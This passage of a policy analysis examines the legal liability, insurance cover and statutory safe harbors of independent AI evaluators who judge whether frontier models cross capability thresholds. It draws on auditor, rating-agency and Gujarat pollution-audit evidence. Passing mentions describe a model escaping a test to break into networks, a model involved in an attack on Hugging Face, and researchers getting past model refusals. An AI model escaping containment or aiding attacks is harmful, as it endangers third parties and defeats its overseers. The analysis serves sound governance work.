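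A contract can also protect the evaluator by capping the developer's claim. If the cap is the $400,000 fee, the expected cost of declaring a crossing falls from $350,000 to $14,000, almost the same as the cost of clearing. But the cap does not cover the evaluator's own legal fees, and $1 million of those would raise the expected cost to $49,000. An evaluator that published on its own initiative has no cap, but in the US it can usually rely on the opinion defence and the actual malice rule. If those two protections reduced the chance of a $10 million cost from 5% to 0.5%, the expected cost of declaring a crossing would be $35,000.

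The third premise is true of the patients but not of everyone who loses from a wrongful clearance. An insurer that received the report before covering the developer is as easy to identify as the developer and has as much money for lawyers. If an insurer's claim had the same 5% chance of costing the evaluator $10 million, it would add $150,000 to the expected cost of clearing.

The table shows how the comparison changes under different assumptions. If the probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold is higher than the figure in the last column, declaring a crossing is cheaper for the evaluator than not declaring one.

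| Assumption | Cost of declaring | Cost of clearing | Declaring is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $350,000 | $12,000 | 93% |
| Opinion and malice defences cut the developer's chance to 0.5% | $35,000 | $12,000 | 56% |
| Contract caps the developer's claim at $400,000, ignoring legal fees | $14,000 | $12,000 | 33% |
| Developer waives all its claims | $0 | $12,000 | 0% |
| Evaluator could pay a $1 billion catastrophe judgment in full | $350,000 | $600,000 | 20% |

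A full waiver reverses the bias. The patients did not sign it, so clearing still costs the evaluator $12,000, and an evaluator that cared only about liability would declare a crossing whenever it had any doubt. The incentive is weak, since $12,000 is 3% of the fee, but the developer would be right to object to it. With the cap, the evaluator in effect treats a wrongful clearance as twice as bad as a wrongful crossing. That ratio seems reasonable for a threshold meant to prevent serious harm, and much better than in the original example, where a wrongful crossing counts 12.5 times as much as a wrongful clearance.

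These figures are averages, and an evaluator might give extra weight to a claim that would close it down. But to offset the difference in the original example, it would have to consider losing all its assets about 29 times worse than the dollar amount alone implies. It would also fear the developer's claim, since a $10 million loss would take half its assets.

Concern for reputation can push an evaluator towards either finding. Scholl mentions in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. But Scholl also points out that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A public scandal also requires somebody to trace the harm to the evaluator, whereas developers learn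 quickly which evaluators are strict.

### Why limited assets leave most of the harm with others

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). An evaluator with $20 million can pay at most 2% of a $1 billion judgment. The victims, their insurers, the developer or the government would bear the rest.

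The evaluator's expected share is smaller still, because most victims will not win a judgment against it. Suppose a wrongful clearance has a 2% chance of leading to $1 billion in harm, and a court holds the evaluator liable in one such case out of ten. If there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, clearing it causes expected harm of $6 million. The evaluator's expected payment is $12,000, or 0.2% of that harm. If $100,000 of extra testing could prevent the harm, society would gain greatly, but the evaluator would lose $88,000 unless the developer paid for the tests.

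Limited assets also protect the evaluator from the developer's $300 million claim, but less completely, because the evaluator could pay about 7% of it. Some of the developer's loss is not a loss to society, because customers may buy a competitor's model instead of the delayed one. A hospital attack brings other businesses little comparable gain.

### What auditors and rating agencies did when liability changed

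Financial auditors face a similar choice when a client is in trouble. They must decide whether to include a going-concern warning, which tells readers of their report that the company may not survive. This is like declaring that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, because the warning is bad news for the client and can do damage if it is wrong. But auditors mostly fear lawsuits from investors who received no warning.

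In 1995 Congress made those lawsuits harder to bring with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which also limited many auditors to paying their own share of the damages. Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarises a study of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the act, auditors were less likely to have warned about a company before it failed. The drop was among companies under low financial stress, where auditors had more room for judgment.

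A later study, Geiger and Raghunandan's *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (2002), examined audit reports on 1,871 troubled companies from three periods, whether or not the companies failed. Auditors were less likely to issue warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000, after adjusting for company size, financial stress and default. Because the study compared different periods, other changes during the 1990s may explain part of the decline.

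Fewer warnings do not necessarily mean worse audits, either. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of audit offices, notes that going-concern warnings have preceded only about half of bankruptcies. It adds that auditors have less reason to please a failing client, because it is unlikely to provide much future income. Still, the finding about mildly stressed companies is consistent with liability mattering most in close cases, which threshold findings often are.

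Credit ratings provide a test in the other direction. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, investors suing a rating agency no longer had to prove actual malice, only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. In practice, the change threatened agencies that rated bonds too highly, since investors rarely sue over a low rating on a company that stays solvent.

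*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. After the act, the odds of a "false warning", a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. In industries where Fitch had a small market share, they were 8.21 times as high. The paper attributes this difference to reputation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future income to protect where they faced less competition.

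Their definition of a false warning is too broad. A speculative-grade rating does not predict default within a year, and many of the ratings they counted as false warnings may have been sound. The market's response is better evidence. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade before the act and 0.65% after the act, which suggests that investors learned less from downgrades once agencies had a legal reason to issue them. The financial crisis could have affected the results, although Dimitrov and colleagues report similar findings after controlling for economic conditions.

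More liability may have made agencies more careful as well as more pessimistic. After the act, they required more quarters of supporting financial results before raising a rating, according to *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies* (2022). The extra evidence is useful if it made ratings more accurate, but waiting for it also delays upgrades for companies that deserve them.

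These studies support the idea that evaluators would favour whichever finding is legally safer, but they do not show that a clearance is the safer one. Auditors and rating agencies were in more danger of being sued for reports that were too favourable than for reports that were too harsh. Companies with poor ratings also had money to sue and contracts to sue under, but *Compuware* shows how hard it was for them to win. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if its liability were capped and if insurers or investors formally relied on its reports. The asymmetry argument fits a hired evaluator without a cap much better.

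Evaluators can also avoid both risks by saying less. Dodd-Frank would have exposed rating agencies to liability as named experts in securities filings, so they refused to be named. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement to disclose ratings in filings for those securities. An AI evaluator could report a list of scores and refuse to say whether the model had crossed the threshold. That might be honest if the evidence is ambiguous, but a developer or regulator that needs an answer would have paid for a report without one.

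### Losing access without being sued

Evaluators may care more about keeping a client than about avoiding a lawsuit. According to CalMatters, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which they want to keep working with.

METR takes no payment, so its main concern is access and free credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR ran the investigation with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could easily replace that support if a developer withdrew it.

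METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report despite the soft pressure, and Anthropic still gave METR employee-level access later in 2026. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation by then, and a smaller evaluator might not have been treated the same way. Outsiders also cannot see what evaluators decide to leave out.

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example expects $2 million of further work from the developer, and declaring a crossing adds a 10% chance of losing it. The expected cost is $200,000, far more than the $14,000 it faces under a liability cap. The evaluator bears this cost even when its finding is correct. An evaluator that is certain of a crossing has little to fear from a negligence claim, but the developer can still hire someone else next time, even if it has waived its legal claims.

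Competition can make this pressure worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger, and their ratings were less informative about risk. By one of their estimates, companies with speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

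Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have attracted Fitch and also weakened the ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several such explanations and found, for example, that Fitch's growth was unrelated to industry profits or demand for debt, and that accounting data predicted default just as well where competition was high. Their evidence is fairly persuasive, but it does not show whether companies shopped for better ratings or the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. A larger market of AI evaluators could have either problem if developers choose their own evaluators.

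### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator at 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

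- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to factories that had kept the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories complied, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. Many auditors had probably not taken full measurements, since factories paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, which was often less than the work cost.

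Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement. In response, the factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

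The experiment is evidence about the influence of clients and the value of checking, not about liability, because it did not change anyone's right to sue. Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison was not randomized.

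An engineer testing for pollution can measure smoke with standard equipment, whereas two competent AI evaluators may disagree about how to score cheating. But a developer can preserve a model exactly as it was, so a second evaluator can repeat a test under better conditions than the engineers had in Gujarat.

### Letting the state choose the evaluator

California is considering part of this approach. Random Lengths News reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations from a four-person expert panel that included the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield. The panel recommended that California consider having state officials assign evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. It also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise.

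Licensing may not be enough. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the state already certified auditors, barred factories from using the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and could remove auditors who filed false reports. These rules did little good because the regulator seldom checked the reports. California would need somebody to repeat a sample of tests, and the developer would have to give that person the same access as the original evaluator.

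It would also have to decide who pays. The panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which suggests that it expects companies to keep paying them. A developer that pays a fixed fee to an evaluator it did not choose has less influence than one that can switch evaluators, but it could still delay payment or dispute the bill. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists prefers that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, which Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

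Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to improve safety testing. An evaluator that gets work regardless of how well it tests has little reason to develop better methods. But he also argues that without random assignment, evaluators will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat could address both problems, because it let auditors earn more by doing better work but not by pleasing the factory. California could give more assignments to evaluators whose findings hold up when someone repeats their tests.

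Random assignment also works best when many evaluators can do the job. In its second year the Gujarat experiment could draw on 34 audit firms, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. These evaluators also specialise, and a lottery should not assign a cyber evaluation to a biology specialist. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. An evaluator could stay with a developer for three years, provided the developer could not end the assignment early or decide whether to renew it.

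As a different safeguard, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have called on companies to give several evaluation groups the same access that their own safety staff have. Unlike the competitors that Becker and Milbourn studied, these groups would test the same model instead of competing to be the only one hired. An evaluator that wrongly cleared a model would risk being contradicted by another group within weeks. But if all the groups depended on the developer for future access, they would all feel the pressure that Saurous described.

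Having the state assign evaluators reduces their fear of losing clients but could increase their risk of being sued. A developer may hesitate to sue an evaluator it chose and wants to work with again, but it has less reason to hold back from suing one the state imposed on it. It may also refuse to accept a liability cap for an assigned evaluator. California would therefore have to include a cap in the terms of every assignment, or the expected cost of declaring a crossing could return to $350,000.

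## Professional liability insurance for evaluators

Professional liability insurance covers claims that a firm did its work carelessly, and usually the cost of defending against them. US insurers often call it errors and omissions cover, and British insurers call it professional indemnity. A $10 million policy would protect the evaluator well in the delay case if the contract also capped the developer's claim. In the hospital case it might pay nothing, because many policies exclude bodily injury.

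### How a policy works

Professional liability insurance applies to claims made over the insured's professional services. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023), a US policy form, covers "actual or alleged" mistakes, so the insurer also pays to defend an evaluator that did nothing wrong. Hiscox's *Professional insurance portfolio* (2025), a British wording for technology companies, covers claims including negligent misrepresentation and product disparagement, but only if they arise from work for a client in an activity listed in the policy's schedule. An evaluator that publishes on its own initiative has no client, so it may not be covered. METR's unpaid work for Anthropic would probably qualify, because the wording does not require a client to pay.

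These policies are "claims-made", so the policy in force when the claim arrives pays, not the one in force during the test. If a test in 2026 leads to a lawsuit in 2029, the evaluator needs a policy in 2029 that covers work done in 2026. Embroker excludes claims over circumstances the firm's leaders knew about before the policy began, so an evaluator that discovers a scoring error in March cannot buy cover for it in April. It should tell its existing insurer instead. Under Hiscox's *Professional indemnity for technology companies* (2021), an earlier edition of the British wording, a later claim then counts as made on the date of that notice.

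The evaluator pays the first part of a claim, called the retention or excess, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Legal costs may count towards the limit, and Beazley's *AFB Media Tech* (2016) warns that they can use up all of it. Under the 2021 Hiscox wording, the insurer paid legal costs on top of the limit, but only a proportionate share of them if the claim exceeded the limit. With a $10 million limit and a $40 million settlement, the insurer would pay a quarter of the legal costs. The wording also treated all claims with the same original cause as one claim, so every patient injured in the same attack would share one limit.

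### Exclusions that matter to evaluators

The 2025 Hiscox wording excludes bodily injury unless a client sues because the insured's own technology failed. The 2021 edition had a more useful exception for injuries arising directly from advice given for a fee, as long as nobody sued in the US or Canada. A threshold report arguably counts as such advice, but the exception would not have helped an unpaid evaluator. Embroker offers separate cover for injuries that are the "direct result" of the insured's services. In the hospital case, Embroker's lawyers would argue that the injuries were an indirect result of the evaluator's services because a criminal carried out the attack.

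Cyber exclusions are poorly suited to a firm that tests hacking ability. The 2021 Hiscox wording excluded any claim to which a cyberattack contributed, except certain claims by clients over work such as hosting or security. Hiscox's *Summary of change* (2025) reports that the newer edition adds a separate overall limit for those client claims. The newer edition also defines "hacker" to include an AI system that tries to gain unauthorised access. Under a policy that combined this definition with the 2021 exclusion, an evaluator would have no cover if a model escaped from a test and broke into a stranger's network.

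Some policies do not cover contractual promises that go beyond reasonable care. A specimen policy from the US insurer Corvus excludes express warranties and guarantees of this kind, whereas Hiscox covers a client's claim for breach of contract. An evaluator's specific promise about scoring may therefore be uninsured, and breach of that promise is the developer's simplest claim in the delay case.

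Insurers also exclude intentional wrongs. Embroker pays to defend a fraud allegation until a final ruling establishes dishonesty, and the insured must then repay the legal costs. If a developer accuses an evaluator of knowingly publishing a false score, the evaluator therefore gets a defence, but it could lose its cover if the developer proves the accusation.

A policy can also affect how an evaluator corrects a mistake. Under the 2021 Hiscox wording, the insured could not admit liability without written consent. An evaluator that has to withdraw a clearance should publish the corrected facts promptly and leave the question of fault to its insurer. The 2025 edition covers some of the cost of fixing an error that would probably lead to a larger covered claim, but not the insured's own salaries. If the evaluator in the delay case noticed its error after a week, the insurer might pay a second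 firm $400,000 to repeat the tests, far less than the developer's loss of $3.3 million a day.

### A $10 million policy in the two invented cases

Suppose that in the hospital case, the evaluator's policy has a $250,000 retention and legal costs count towards the limit. The evaluator spends $2 million on its defence and loses, the patients win $50 million, and the developer is bankrupt.

| Claim | Insurer pays | Evaluator pays | Damages left unpaid |
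|---|---|---|---|
| Delay case, with a $400,000 contractual cap | $2.15 million | $250,000 | None |
| Delay case, $300 million with no cap | $10 million | $20 million | $272 million |
| Delay case, no cap, and the policy excludes the broken promise | Nothing | $20 million | $282 million |
| Hospital case, and the policy excludes injury | Nothing | $20 million | $32 million |
| Hospital case, and the policy covers injury | $10 million | $20 million | $22 million |

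Insurance works best in the first row, where it mostly pays legal fees. Without a cap on liability, the policy delays the evaluator's bankruptcy but does not prevent it.

Insurance would protect some of the people who lost money by relying on the clearance better than others. The bank's $5 million claim and the insurer's $10 million claim are for negligent misrepresentation, which Hiscox covers, but the two claims might have to share one $10 million limit. A broad cyber exclusion could bar coverage even for the bank's claim, because the developer withdrew the model after a cyberattack. Embroker excludes claims arising from the purchase of securities, so the investor who bought shares in the developer could recover only from the evaluator's own assets.

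### What the EU requires of notified bodies

Article 31(9) of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the act's requirements. According to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, a notified body does not need insurance if the member state where it is established assumes the liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The article sets no minimum amount of insurance.

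artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31* gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which the article applies. The duties on the high-risk systems themselves come later. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

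The insurance requirement in Article 31 of the EU AI Act applies to notified bodies, which only some high-risk systems need. General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter that does not use notified bodies, so METR does not become a notified body by testing Claude, even if the testing is part of the developer's compliance with the act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but Article 31 does not require them to carry insurance either.

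The rules for medical devices are more demanding. Annex VII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) has the same basic duty and exceptions, but requires the scope and value of the cover to match the notified body's activities, their geographic reach and the risks of the devices it certifies. The insurance must also cover cases where the body has to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The regulation sets no figure in euros. The reference to geographic reach seems particularly sensible after the PIP litigation, which involved women in several countries.

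The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2019-6-Rev.5* (2019) states that following official guidance can reduce a notified body's liability risk, because the EU's highest court often refers to such guidance. Insurers of AI evaluators have much less guidance against which to judge an applicant.

### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Many evaluators also buy general liability insurance, which normally covers bodily injury and property damage. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) unit drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces them:

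- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies covering products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Every model in this field fits that definition. The exclusions do not require the insured to have built the model, so an insurer could apply CG 40 47 to the hospital patients' claim against the evaluator. The evaluator would then have no injury cover from either kind of policy. The exclusion might also endanger the separate injury cover that Embroker offers, because that cover requires the insured to keep a general liability policy that expressly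 covers bodily injury.

These forms do not change professional liability policies, but other exclusions do. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Evaluators use generative AI in every test, so a policy with that clause would be almost worthless to them. The insurer Berkley has a similarly broad exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies.

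It is not yet clear how many insurers use these exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly in most kinds of policy, though she thought some would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them.

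Several insurers advertise AI cover. Hiscox (2025) promises explicit cover for those who "use, build and advise on" AI, but its policy wording describes the covered advice as advice on the benefits or limitations of using AI in a specific client's business. A report on whether a model can attack a power grid does not obviously fit that description. Insurance Innovation Reporter's *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products* describes cover for errors introduced by generative AI, biased hiring decisions and faulty risk assessments, which are mostly problems for businesses that use AI. An evaluator should ask the insurer to list "testing and reporting on third parties' AI models" as an insured activity and to confirm in writing whether the policy covers injuries that a tested model later causes.

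The insurer Chubb suggests that brokers ask whether an exclusion applies even if AI only partly caused a loss. The answer would matter greatly in the hospital case, where a criminal, a developer and an evaluator all contributed to the harm.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers are good at pricing losses that happen independently. Suppose one insurer covers 100 evaluators, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. The average cost is $100,000 a year per evaluator. If the claims are independent, there will be four or fewer in more than 99% of years, and a $40 million reserve will cover them.

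Suppose all 100 evaluators use the same scoring software, so a single flaw would produce 100 claims at once. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the average cost is still $100,000 per evaluator, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. If keeping money in reserve costs 8% a year, that adds $800,000 to each evaluator's premium, compared with $32,000 when the claims are independent. The total premium of $900,000 is more than twice the evaluation fee in the invented cases.

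Real evaluators fall between these extremes because they share some benchmarks and methods but test different models. An insurer can keep its exposure manageable by setting low limits, as long as it does not also cover the developer and the hospital. However, low limits leave more of the loss with the victims and do not reduce the size of the catastrophe.

Insurers have very little claims history for evaluators, since the AI lawsuits of 2026 have targeted developers. If the annual chance of a $10 million claim could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the average annual cost could be anywhere from $10,000 to $500,000. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range or refuse to sell. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most plausible for the operational risks of using AI, and less so for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also warn that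 auditors with little capital may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where outside assessment is most valuable.

### Whether cover weakens care

An evaluator that knows somebody else will pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Insurers limit this effect by making the evaluator pay the first part of any claim (the retention) and by charging careless firms more. They can also refuse to cover an evaluator that does not read a sample of its transcripts or keep its records. Insurance might even make an evaluator that has $20 million take more care, because the insurer would have another $10 million at stake.

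The terms of an evaluator's insurance may affect its findings as much as whether it is insured at all. In the earlier example of an evaluator with no liability cap, declaring a crossing was cheaper for the evaluator than declaring none only if the chance of a true crossing was above 93%. Suppose insurance covers the developer's claim above a $250,000 retention but excludes the patients' injuries. The evaluator's average cost for wrongly declaring a crossing falls from $500,000 to $12,500, while a wrongful clearance still costs it $40,000. Declaring a crossing is now cheaper if the chance of a true crossing is above about 24%.

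An insurer that pays when an evaluator wrongly finds that a model crossed a threshold, but not for injuries after an evaluator wrongly clears one, has more reason to prevent the first mistake. It might require a second review of every finding that a model crossed a threshold, but not check how the evaluator reached its clearances. A policy that covered both mistakes would give the insurer a reason to want accurate findings in either direction.

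Insurers may also become important readers of evaluations. Miles Brundage, founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits, expects that insurers could demand audits before covering AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* notes that the AI Underwriting Company is among AVERI's funders. If insurers did demand audits, evaluators would get more work, but more readers could sue them.

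### Whether the law should make cover compulsory

The main duties that California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 place on auditors concern independence, methods, reports and records, not insurance. California could consider insurance when it writes its criteria for designating IVOs. A developer's contract with an auditor can already require proof of insurance.

The best argument for compulsory insurance is that injured people could collect more. This holds only if the law also specifies what the policy must cover. A rule requiring $10 million of professional liability insurance would not help the hospital's patients if the policy excluded bodily injury.

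Compulsory cover could also exclude useful evaluators. A large contractor could afford a $300,000 premium, and a well-funded nonprofit such as METR probably could too, but a small university group that tests models for free has no fees to pay it with. If few insurers offered cover, they would in effect decide who could evaluate AI, and they might prefer large firms with conventional methods over specialists who find new dangers.

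The EU's word "appropriate" allows the insurance requirement to vary with the work. A government could demand substantial cover for a certificate that permits release, but little or none for a published research finding. It could also subsidise premiums for nonprofits, which would be better than letting each developer buy insurance for its own evaluator.

### Pools and public backstops

Evaluators could form an insurance pool to share losses that none of them could bear alone, but there are too few of them to pay for a catastrophe. If 20 evaluators each contributed $200,000 a year, they would need 250 years to collect $1 billion, ignoring interest. The pool could still pay for legal defence and modest claims, and its members would have a reason to check one another's methods.

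A pool funded by developers could pay for much more. Under US nuclear law, each reactor operator buys ordinary insurance, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. If six AI developers each promised up to $200 million after a disaster, they could cover $1.2 billion without keeping most of it in a fund beforehand. In the hospital case, the evaluator's policy would pay its $10 million and the pool would pay the other $42 million or so in damages and legal costs. Because the developers would contribute jointly under fixed rules, the evaluator would not depend on the developer it tested. However, developers might use their influence over the pool to press for lenient testing, so an independent body should run it.

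Under a public backstop, the government pays losses above a set amount. The US has had one for terrorism insurance since 2002. Insurers pay a deductible, and the government covers most of the remaining insured losses, up to an annual maximum. A government can borrow after a disaster and recover the money over many years, so it can handle simultaneous claims better than an insurer or a small pool. But taxpayers would subsidise a risk that developers create, and guaranteed public money could make everyone less careful.

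A developer-funded pool therefore seems the better way to pay for injuries beyond an evaluator's policy limit, and public money would cover only losses too large for the developers. Ordinary insurance could then cover legal costs and smaller claims, which insurers can price more easily. This arrangement would work only if the pool covered bodily injury and AI-assisted cyberattacks, the risks that private policies are most likely to exclude.

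## Statutory safe harbors for good-faith evaluations

A statutory safe harbor removes or limits liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. In debates about AI testing, the term can mean protection for researchers who test a model without permission, for developers whose models pass an audit, or for evaluators sued over their findings. Only protection for evaluators would change the result in the delay case or the hospital case, and neither California nor Congress has enacted it. A bill in Congress would give licensed evaluators immunity after a catastrophe, but a developer could still sue them over a delayed release.

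### Researchers who test without permission

Developers' terms of service often forbid the methods that outside researchers need to find flaws in publicly available models, such as trying to get past a model's refusals. A researcher who uses these methods can lose access to the model or face a claim under computer crime law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the companies' disclosure rules.

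Most progress since then has been voluntary. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the ban on bypassing technical barriers. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law does not control. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues repeated the request for legal protection and proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems.

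These promises not to sue over access would do little for an evaluator sued over a finding. A developer could still sue over a false score, and so could the hospital's patients, whom the promises don't bind. METR and Apollo Research already have permission to test, so the main beneficiary would be an evaluator that tests a public model uninvited. It would no longer have to worry about breaking the terms of service, but the developer could still sue it for trade libel.

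### How SB 813 began

California's SB 813 started in 2025 as a bill to protect developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version under which the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence to a resulting claim unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

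The committee's analysis criticised this as near-total immunity. In its example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, whose family can sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The analysis also predicted that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, since the only penalty they faced was losing their designation.

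The bill was about developers, but the committee's summary did not limit the defence to them. A certifier sued by the pedestrian's family could apparently have used its own carelessly issued certificate as a defence against liability.

The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption did not cover certifiers, and it gave developers very little protection. A claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a negligence claimant already has to produce evidence of carelessness.

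### What the 2026 act says about liability

The final act contains neither the defence nor the presumption. Section 8898.4, reproduced by GovBuddy, has two provisions on liability.

Under the first provision, the act does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". Suppose a standard under the act calls for ten attempts at each task and an evaluator makes one. The patients in the hospital case could not win just by proving that, but they could still offer it as evidence that the evaluator was careless, because the provision limits only the act's own effect and does not change negligence law.

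The second provision applies when somebody claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. If an audit followed a standard identified under the act, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the hospital case, the developer could show the jury the evaluator's audit, but the jury could still find the developer negligent. The Consumer Attorneys of California took a similar position when they opposed the 2025 bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards.

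Neither provision expressly gives an evaluator immunity. The second could even increase the evaluator's legal risk, because patients who sue only the developer have a reason to challenge the audit that the developer relies on. Their expert would go through the transcripts and explain what a careful tester would have done. If the developer then went bankrupt, the patients would already have most of the evidence they needed to sue the evaluator.

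An evaluator might itself invoke the second provision if a model escaped during a test and damaged another company's computers, since the evaluator was using the model. But compliance with an audit standard would be only one piece of evidence about whether the evaluator had isolated the model properly.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has sponsors from both parties, would protect evaluators directly. Its 22 July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require the largest developers, those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six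 months.

Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune from all federal and state claims for loss relating to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The IVO only needs to have held a licence when it assessed the model, so it would keep its immunity even if its testing was careless.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a 2005 law on emergency vaccines and drugs. The claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that followed the act and all of the department's rules, guidelines and recommendations cannot have committed wilful misconduct.

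The 2005 law also set up a fund to compensate people injured by the vaccines and drugs it covers. The FRONTIER Act creates no such fund, and its exception does not cover financial losses. If an IVO deliberately lied in a report and a catastrophe followed, an insurer that lost $10 million by relying on the report would apparently have no claim against the IVO.

The bill's effect on the hospital case depends on the scale of the attack. Like California's SB 53, the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If a careless clearance led to an attack that seriously injured 40 patients, they could probably sue the IVO under ordinary law. If the attack seriously injured 60, they could not, which is strange because it makes the evaluator safer from lawsuits when more people are hurt. The IVO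 might argue that even the smaller attack was the materialization of a risk that could have hurt more than 50 people, and the bill's wording leaves some room for that.

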